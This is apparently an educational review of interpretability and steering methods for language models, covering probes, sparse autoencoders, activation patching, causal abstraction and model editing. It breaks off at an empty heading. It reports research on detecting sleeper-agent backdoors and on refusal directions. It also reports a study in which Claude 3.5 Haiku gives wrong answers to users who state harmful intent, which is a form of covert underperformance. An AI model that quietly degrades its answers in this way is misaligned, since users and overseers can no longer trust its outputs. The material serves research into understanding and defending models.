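# Describing and Controlling Neural Networks: Can Interpretability Tools Change What a Model Does?

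## What it means to describe a network and to control it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is needed because developers write the procedure by which a network learns but not what it learns. A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model answered one question and declined another. Researchers have built tools that find some order in these numbers, and many also want to use the tools to change what a model does.

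Take two claims about Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google:

- This direction tells us whether the model recognises a name.
- Adding this direction makes the model admit that it does not know.

A direction is, roughly, a pattern across the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. One claim describes the model and the other is about controlling it. Both rest on experiments by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Do I Know This Entity?*

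The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched for directions that were active on one group and almost never on the other. The best "unknown" direction worked for all four kinds of name. It was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", while a matching "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

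To test whether the "unknown" direction could control the model's behavior, the researchers asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names and added the direction to its internal state. The model then declined to answer almost every time, for all four kinds of name. The effect was weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In one example, however, the steered model also declined a question about a very well-known basketball player, so "admit" overstates what it was doing. The intervention produced refusals whether or not the model had the facts. The direction is a good detector of unknown names, but a developer who adds it to every question does not get a model that declines exactly when it lacks the facts.

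### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, *h*, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position also has a residual stream, which is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A researcher can try to control the model by adding another vector to this stream after a given layer, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

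An activation with *d* numbers in it is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector *r* in that space, and the dot product *r·h* measures how far the activation extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode concepts as directions, with strength given by length and combination by addition:

*h* ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each *f* is the direction for one concept, and each *a* is the strength of that concept in the current input. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers some. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Many researchers also suspect that models encode more concepts than the space has dimensions. If that is right, the directions cannot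 all be at right angles, so pushing an activation along one of them also moves it along others. Side effects would then result from this geometry as well as from poor technique.

Probes and the logit lens are two common tools for reading activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations, such as activations from true and false sentences. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space. The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end to score every possible next token. The resulting scores show which tokens the activation favours at that stage.

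A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, often tens of thousands of entries. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation, *z* is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets the price of using many features at once. (Variants differ in how they enforce sparsity.) Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The Gemma directions came from SAEs, and Ferrando and colleagues found them by checking which dictionary entries separated their known names from their unknown ones.

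*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes all of these tools with one scheme. Each tool translates an activation into quantities that a person can name. If the translation can be reversed, a researcher can edit one of these quantities, translate the result back into an activation, and let the model continue its computation from there.

### The steering operation

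The most common way to make such an edit is to add a vector while the model runs:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector for the concept or behaviour, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α reverses the direction of the change. The researcher also has to choose a layer, and usually the token positions. Changing an early layer leaves more of the network to respond, but the network may not represent the concept there yet. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separated known from unknown names appeared in the middle layers, with scores peaking around layer 9. Ferrando and colleagues applied the vector at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that close the user's question.

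The vector can be an SAE feature or the weights of a probe. Often it is simply a difference in means:

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation, at the chosen layer and position, over examples with the property, and μ₋ is the mean over examples without it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this recipe for refusal. Its researchers averaged activations over prompts that the model ought to decline, did the same for harmless prompts, subtracted, and scaled the result to unit length. With a unit vector *r* it is also possible to take a direction out instead of adding it, *h′* = *h* − (*r·h*)*r*, which leaves the activation with no component along *r* at all. This is ablation.

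The same subtraction can produce a detector. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. MacDiarmid's group took the difference in mean activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They then scored each new input by the dot product of its activations with this direction. Triggered inputs scored higher than ordinary ones in over 99% of pairings. The detector could work this well even if the direction had no influence on the bad behaviour.

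There is a simple piece of algebra behind the gap between detecting and steering. If *r* is a unit vector and *h′* = *h* + α*r*, then

*r·h′* = *r·h* + α

Adding the vector therefore changes the reading along *r* by exactly α in any network and for any direction, even a meaningless one. Whether the model's answer also changes depends on what the later layers do with the new vector.

Choosing α is harder than the formula suggests. Ferrando and colleagues used values between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. They also printed the model's replies, at a range of strengths, when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player the model does not know, was born. With no steering it answered Berlin. At 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to such information, at 400 that it could find nothing about him, and at 500, inside the chosen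 range, it called him a professional soccer player. At 600 it declined to answer again. By 1,200 the reply began with a stray fragment of a word. One question proves little, but the replies to this one did not change smoothly as α increased.

A broader test found a similar limit. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated graders scored steered answers for how strongly they showed an intended trait, and for coherence and relevance to the question. For most traits, expression peaked at a moderate α and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped throughout, and approached zero at the largest values. (The coefficients there ran from 1 to 20, but values of α from different methods are not comparable, since the vectors differ in length. Bhalla and colleagues compare methods by how far the activation actually moved.)

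### Four claims and the test each one needs

People use the word "control" for results of very different strength. We can separate four claims about a direction or another internal component, each harder to establish than the one before it.

| Name | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The activations carry information about a property. | A probe predicts the property on examples outside its training set, and does clearly better than a probe trained on random labels. |
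| Causal | The thing the probe reads has an effect on the output. | Changing that thing changes the output, and a random change of the same size does not have the same effect. |
| Steerable on average | Intervening on it shifts behaviour the intended way. | Over many inputs, the steered model shows the behaviour more often than the unsteered one. |
| Reliable control | Intervening on it delivers a specified behaviour on new inputs, at little cost, and at least as well as simpler means. | The researcher fixes the behaviour and the settings in advance, scores new inputs one by one, measures damage to other abilities, and runs prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. |

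A flexible enough probe can find patterns that the network doesn't use, which is why the comparison with random labels matters. Even a real signal may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses, not as evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

To test whether a network uses a direction that researchers can read from it, they have to intervene. They can ablate the direction, or use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. A positive result is informative if random changes fail to produce it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction,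 and refusals fell sharply. They also steered with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength, to see how much of the effect any change of that strength would produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is more guarded about what such interventions establish. It presents adding and ablating a direction as tests of whether the direction is relevant to refusal, but not as proof of causal mediation, which would mean that the model's own route from prompt to refusal runs through that direction.

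An average shift doesn't show how many individual replies changed. If refusals rise from 30 in 100 questions to 60, 30 replies may have become refusals while the rest stayed the same, or 40 may have become refusals while 10 refusals became answers. This may not matter much for research, since either result shows an effect, but it matters to a developer who is responsible for each reply.

People usually have the fourth claim in mind when they say that interpretability will let developers specify a behaviour and obtain it. Here, "prescriptive control" means only this fourth claim, reliable control, though it is not an established technical term. The definition includes the requirement to match simpler means because, if a sentence in the prompt gets the same behaviour with less damage, knowledge of the model's internals has not added to the developer's control, even if it has added to someone's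 understanding. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar demand when they score interventions for both success and coherence, and plain prompting performed best in their tests.

By these standards, the Gemma result strongly supports the first three claims but leaves the fourth open. Ferrando and colleagues write that they can control the model's tendency to refuse, and they can shift it on average. But their refusal experiment included no prompting or fine-tuning baseline, and it was not designed to show that the model refuses in the right cases.

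### Two research programmes and two inferences

Work on the internals of networks has grown out of two programmes with different aims. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define its goal as turning learned computations into human-understandable algorithms and concepts that give "a granular, causal understanding". It works from the bottom up, starting with neurons, features and attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) and building up to circuits, which are sets of these parts that carry out a task together. So far it has mainly produced descriptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly studied which mechanisms networks have learned and remains largely qualitative.

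*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a top-down approach that looks for directions corresponding to high-level concepts such as honesty, then reads and manipulates them, without first working out the underlying circuits. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines representation engineering as techniques that manipulate a model's representations in order to control its behaviour.

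In practice the two overlap. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that activation patching, a standard mechanistic tool, could also count as a very fine-grained form of representation engineering. The Gemma study contains both kinds of work. The difference in aim still matters because each programme relies on a different inference.

Knowing how a network produces a behaviour can help us change that behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that we can. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that philosophers of science value mechanistic explanations partly because they support intervention. An account of which parts do what also indicates which parts to alter, whereas a merely descriptive model, which does not try to capture causes, offers no such guidance. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally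 validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control, because it may be one of several that produce the behaviour, and other components may compensate when a researcher disables it. Descriptions that rest on probes alone give weaker grounds still for expecting control. Researchers use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the features that predict a behaviour are not the ones that steer it.

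The other inference is from control to description. If adding a vector for honesty makes a model more honest, that is evidence that the vector is how the model represents honesty, but it doesn't prove it. Wehner and colleagues list this inference among the advantages of representation engineering, since observing the expected effect "can make us more confident that the right representation" has been found. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure behind refusal, or the whole of it.

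The Gemma direction could be described in two ways. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" direction reduced the attention that later heads paid to the name, including the heads that normally fetch facts about it. The direction might encode the information that a name is unfamiliar, or it might be better described as a signal that suppresses the lookup of facts and happens to be active on unfamiliar names in ordinary text. Both descriptions predict that adding the vector will produce refusals, so we cannot tell from the refusals which is correct.

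## Experiments that locate causes inside a network

To choose between the two descriptions of the Gemma direction, a researcher has to examine the steps between the name and the refusal. Mechanistic interpretability has interventions for this that alter activations, as steering does, but are meant to test an explanation of how the network works. The researcher changes something inside the network and checks whether the explanation predicted the result.

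### Patching and ablation

Activation patching needs three runs of the same model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with sentences about landmarks:

1. Clean run: the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head.
2. Corrupted run: the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
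3. Patched run: the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites that one component's activation with the saved one.

If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the location. Researchers usually measure the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

effect = (logit of "Paris" − logit of "Rome") in the patched run − the same difference in the corrupted run

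Repeating the third run for every component, layer and token position produces a map of where the effect is large. The map depends on which two prompts are used. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in age and material as well as city, and a patch carries over whatever the component encodes about any of these. Makelov and colleagues therefore patch only between prompts that differ in the one property they want to locate.

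Ablation can remove a whole component as well as a single direction. The researcher sets the component's activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input, and measures how far performance falls. This tests whether performance depends on the component, whereas the Eiffel Tower patch tests whether the component is enough to restore "Paris". The results can differ because other components may compensate for the one removed. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found backup components that stay inactive until a researcher disables another one.

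### Matching a network to an algorithm

Neither method shows what a component computes. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the network with a complete algorithm, one intervention at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a small puzzle. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

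- B₁: do the items in the left pair match?
- B₂: do the items in the right pair match?

It then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small hand-built network for the puzzle, with inputs x₁ to x₄. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). Both are zero exactly when x₃ equals x₄, so together they are a candidate for B₂.

An interchange intervention tests this candidate using a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1, and a source input, such as 0, 1, 1, 1. On the base, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher sets B₂ in the algorithm to its value on the source, where the right pair matches, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the two neurons' values from the source run, (0, 0), over their values in the base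 run, (0, 1). If the neurons play the same causal role as B₂, the network's answer should also change to "yes".

The algorithm counts as a correct account of the network if the two agree in this way under every such intervention. Formally,

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L*ᵢ is the network after intervention *i*, *H* is the algorithm, ω matches each intervention on the network to one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. This condition is much stricter than requiring the network and the algorithm to give the same answers on ordinary inputs, because different algorithms can give identical answers until someone changes an intermediate value.

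Researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) hold in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an algorithm with 100% accuracy faithfully explains the network under the interventions performed, but that 100% is uncommon.

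Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the puzzle, they could not match the algorithm to any sets of neurons, but they could match it after rotating the space of activations. They find such rotations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a rotation under which swapping values along certain axes produces the algorithm's answers. Because DAS learns the rotation, it fits part of the explanation to the data.

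Wu and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In a typical one, Mary and John go shopping, and the sentence breaks off just before naming the person John hands some milk to. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. One step in a plausible algorithm is to work out whether the repeated name came first or second. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 carried this variable with about 70% accuracy. When they looked for the variable in that layer's attention heads, no head scored above 0% alone, and the two that mattered most stayed below 20% together. Many heads contributed to the signal in that direction.

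Locating a variable can also give some control over it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) learn a small subspace that carries the choice among possible answers listed by the researcher, such as the four labels of a multiple-choice question. They trained the subspace for localisation and control together. The researcher could then request an answer directly, with no source prompt to copy from, and the model gave the requested answer for 94.8% of held-out requests. The control was precise, but the tasks had a short list of possible answers. Muratore and Mathis treat locating a variable and controlling it as distinct capabilities, and test both.

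### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic traced a behaviour that bears more directly on safety, and reported it in the company's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a collection of short research notes. They assembled 129 questions with two possible answers each, and paired every question with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all the questions correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they were included, about what guessing would produce. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

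Under harm pressure, the model still seemed to represent the right answer as correct. A feature that is active on correct answers was stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. The problem appeared in the attention heads that normally select the answer. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token, and copies most from the tokens that score highest. Under harm pressure these heads often gave the wrong option the higher score, so the problem arose before the last layers could have reversed a correct choice.

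The researchers then found a refusal feature that appeared to interfere with the scores. They named it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The score drops when this feature is present in the query and a harm-detection feature is present in the key. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the features for correct answers.

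Steering against this one feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Restricting the change to the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, and attention shifted back to the correct options.

This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers on these questions. The restricted version is the most informative evidence because it alters only the route that the explanation identifies. However, the account of that route is incomplete. If harm detection lowers the score of the correct option, weakening the harm-detection feature there should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required changing more layers, including earlier ones. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers. They also found interactions with the part of the activation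 that their features failed to reconstruct, and they ask readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

The result leaves more questions unanswered about control. "Accuracy" here means correctly answering someone who has just announced a harmful purpose, which a developer would not usually want. A developer might prefer an open refusal to a wrong answer, but steering against a refusal feature does not make the model refuse openly. The researchers also used the same 129 questions to identify the feature and to test it, and the note gives no figures for how steering affects other requests. They found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms or ask for help with fraud. If so, removing the feature could change the model's behaviour in those cases too.

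### From locating a fact to editing it

The harm-pressure intervention lasts only while someone keeps applying it. Meng and colleagues (2022) located a fact inside a model and then changed it permanently. They located it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The corrupted run uses the same sentence as the clean run, but the researcher adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The researcher then restores clean activations one place at a time to see where doing so brings back the right city.

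Meng's group used these results to choose where to edit. They worked on the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. Their change to a layer's weights is a rank-one edit:

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

Here *W* is the original weight matrix, and *u* and *v* are vectors. After the edit, the layer adds *u* to its output in proportion to how far its input extends along *v*. If *v* matches the subject and *u* makes the new answer more likely, the edit should change the model's answer about that subject and little else.

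Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing indicates that a model stores a fact, and found that the tracing results barely predict where editing works. Rank-one edits can succeed even on weights that, according to the tracing, do not contain the fact. The two experiments evidently measure different things. Tracing shows where restoring information recovers the original answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can produce a new one.

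Later work also found limits to the edits themselves. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, which found that editing one fact in a model often did not change other facts that logically depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still name Paris when asked which city you can see from the top.

A general account of what MLP layers do helped researchers build editing methods, even though tracing a particular fact is a poor guide to where to apply them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists several editing methods among the field's well-validated applications and attributes them to the idea that MLP layers work as key-value stores, but it describes surgical fixes to models as "not yet fully practical".

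### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for the result of Hase and colleagues. It starts from a problem with patching along a single direction. For a unit vector *v*, this kind of patch changes only the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

*h*_patched = *h*_B + (*v·h*_A − *v·h*_B)*v*

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations on the two prompts. For the patch to change the answer, the reading along *v* must differ between the prompts, and moving along *v* must affect the output. If *v* is a direction the model uses for the concept, it has both properties. But *v* can also acquire them from two unrelated directions:

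*v* = (*v*_disconnected + *v*_dormant) / √2

The activation's value along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later computation. Its value along the dormant direction can affect the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the disconnected direction to shift the activation along the dormant one. This shift changes the answer through a pathway that was inactive in both original runs.

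A three-neuron network shows how this works. It copies its input *x* to the hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals *x*. The signal appears to travel through h₃, since h₁ is disconnected (its output weight is zero) and h₂ is dormant (it is always zero). Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃, even though this patch left h₃ unchanged.

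Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream. In the table, the logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. A drop of more than 100% means that the repeated name now has the higher logit on average.

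| Part replaced | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect on the logits, but patching the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that doesn't affect the MLP's output was removed, as expected if patching activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the intervention creates a variable that the layer did not appear to use.

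They also show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as correct in the three-neuron network, also fails the test for an illusion. Part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output. If the researcher removes that part and repeats the patch from 5 to 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues argue that activations in real networks will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, and that this is an ordinary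 fact about their geometry.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where a direction flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. They see this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can hide how few answers change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. They also criticise the experiment on facts because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to reproduce the source prompt's answer, and it probably would not work for other facts. This weakens the proposed explanation of the editing results, though the algebra linking patches to edits does not depend on that experiment.

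Makelov and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They acknowledge that the labels in the three-neuron network are artificial, because rotating its hidden space swaps the roles of the directions. They argue that the same rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components. They also defend the logit measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each shift the logits by half could together change the answer.

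The two groups disagree more about what to call the effect than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found about 4% accuracy in the MLP activations and 70% in the residual stream. In both studies, the name-order signal appears clearly in the residual stream. The weak MLP result would mislead only someone who relied on the shift in logits without making the other comparisons.

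### When a flexible map can fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the researcher to rotations, which are linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some networks may encode variables in nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

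- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its parts to line up with the steps of the algorithm.

The reason, roughly, is that if an activation still contains everything about the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation from which the remaining layers will produce that answer. The test then measures the map's power and provides little evidence about how the network solves the task.

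The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the problem of Mary and John again, this time with Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

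This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalise that intuition. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Elsewhere, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity without a principled rule for doing so. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear for this reason.

Linearity is not a complete safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an alignment map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In "The woman next to the counter", the swap pushed the model, Pythia 1B, from "is" towards "are". English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one. The map had connected a direction that separates masculine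 from feminine subjects to an unrelated one that changes the verb. Unlike the dormant pathways in GPT-2, both directions can be active when the model runs normally.

The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis, that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable to record whether to carry a one. Earlier attempts to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations had failed, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. Sutter and colleagues then ablated the two dimensions it had identified, and accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated, so the ablation is not conclusive, but a second check was consistent with it. They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space, recorded the model's answers, and found that the direction that separated the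 inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could align.

Another restriction is to require that an alignment work on new inputs. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. But the parasite maps worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, so the new inputs need to differ more from the training prompts than those did.

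Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the theorem on this requirement. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, because someone who had the map could in principle control the network, setting any variable in the algorithm and getting the predicted output. But they argue that such a match is not always a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on cases outside the original test, and perhaps after further training. Suppose a model can judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a researcher has found the variables it uses for prices in Canadian dollars. If these are the model's own variables, they should also help predict when it will succeed with prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps did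 help predict behaviour on changed versions of a task.

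## Steering experiments and how far their effects reach

Most steering experiments test whether adding a particular vector produces a particular behaviour, without first proposing an algorithm that the network might implement. Because there is no proposed mechanism to check, the strength of the result depends on what the researcher compares it with.

### How to run and judge an experiment

A sound steering experiment has five steps:

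1. Build the vector from a set of training examples.
2. Try different layers and strengths on a second set, the development data, and fix the best ones.
3. Apply the vector with these settings to held-out inputs, which played no part in the first two steps.
4. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.
5. Measure fluency and other abilities at the same layer and strength.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, give a good example of the first three steps. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, and most sets test for a single trait. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. They built a vector for each set from 40% of its questions. To do this, they ran the model with each of the two answers filled in and took the difference between the mean activations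 at the answer token. They used another 10% of the questions to choose the layer and the remaining 50% for the test. Layer 13 worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Their score for a single question is

*m* = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

They computed *m* at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. A positive slope means that adding more of the vector makes the trait's answer more likely, as intended, while a negative slope means that it makes that answer less likely.

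Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers, so a researcher who tried seven strengths at each would have 224 settings to choose from, and the best would look good partly by chance. The separate development data guards against this. The vector might also reflect accidents of the training examples, such as their topics, and so work on those examples but fail elsewhere. The held-out questions test for that.

Steering experiments need random vectors for comparison because a long enough vector in any direction disturbs the network, and that disturbance can easily cause some behaviours. For example, a model too disrupted to process a question may decline to answer it. If random vectors of the same length cause as many refusals as the steering vector, the refusals do not depend on its direction. The lengths have to match because longer vectors tend to disturb the network more. The Gemma experiments used random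 SAE features for this comparison.

The last step is there because a steered model can show the intended trait in every reply and still be useless. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reviews the results of Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced the multiple-choice recipe described above. At strengths of 1 and −1, their vectors lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only a couple of percentage points. At large strengths, both GPT-4 and human readers rated the model's open-ended text as worse.

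Researchers need to report any damage steering does to a model's other abilities, alongside the size of the intended effect. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested 29 SAE features and found that MMLU scores fell little at strengths between −5 and 5. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that this test alone cannot distinguish harmless steering from steering that has very little effect.

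### Ways of finding a vector

Researchers have several ways to get a vector, and each rests on different assumptions.

| Vector | How to compute it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Subtract the average activation without the property from the average with it. | The two groups differ on average only in the property, and the same shift suits every input. |
| Principal component | Subtract the activations within each pair of contrasting examples, then find the direction in which these differences vary most. | The property is the largest source of variation among the differences. |
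| Probe weights | Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use its weights. | The direction that best separates the groups is one that later layers use. |
| SAE decoder vector | Choose a feature from the dictionary, and use the vector it adds to the reconstructed activation. | The feature matches the concept, and its label is correct. |
| Learned vector | Adjust a vector by gradient descent until the model produces the desired output. | The training objective captures the behaviour, and the vector also works on other inputs. |

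The difference in means needs little data. Turner and colleagues made an early steering vector in 2023 from a single pair of words, by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". With more examples the vector settles down quickly. For most of the 36 traits that Braun studied, a vector built from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

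Probe weights can point in quite a different direction. One standard classifier, linear discriminant analysis, uses

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little. This is sensible for a classifier, since a small but consistent difference is a good clue. But as with any probe, later layers may not use that difference. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the formula gives the difference in means again.

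A learned vector comes with the weakest guarantee that it corresponds to anything in the model, because gradient descent can use any route that leads to the right output, including dormant pathways of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues optimised a vector until GPT-2 reproduced a chosen sentence almost perfectly.

The weak point of an SAE feature is its label. Dictionaries are too large for people to read through, so a second language model usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it. This procedure doesn't test how turning the feature up changes the original model's behavior.

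### Golden Gate Claude

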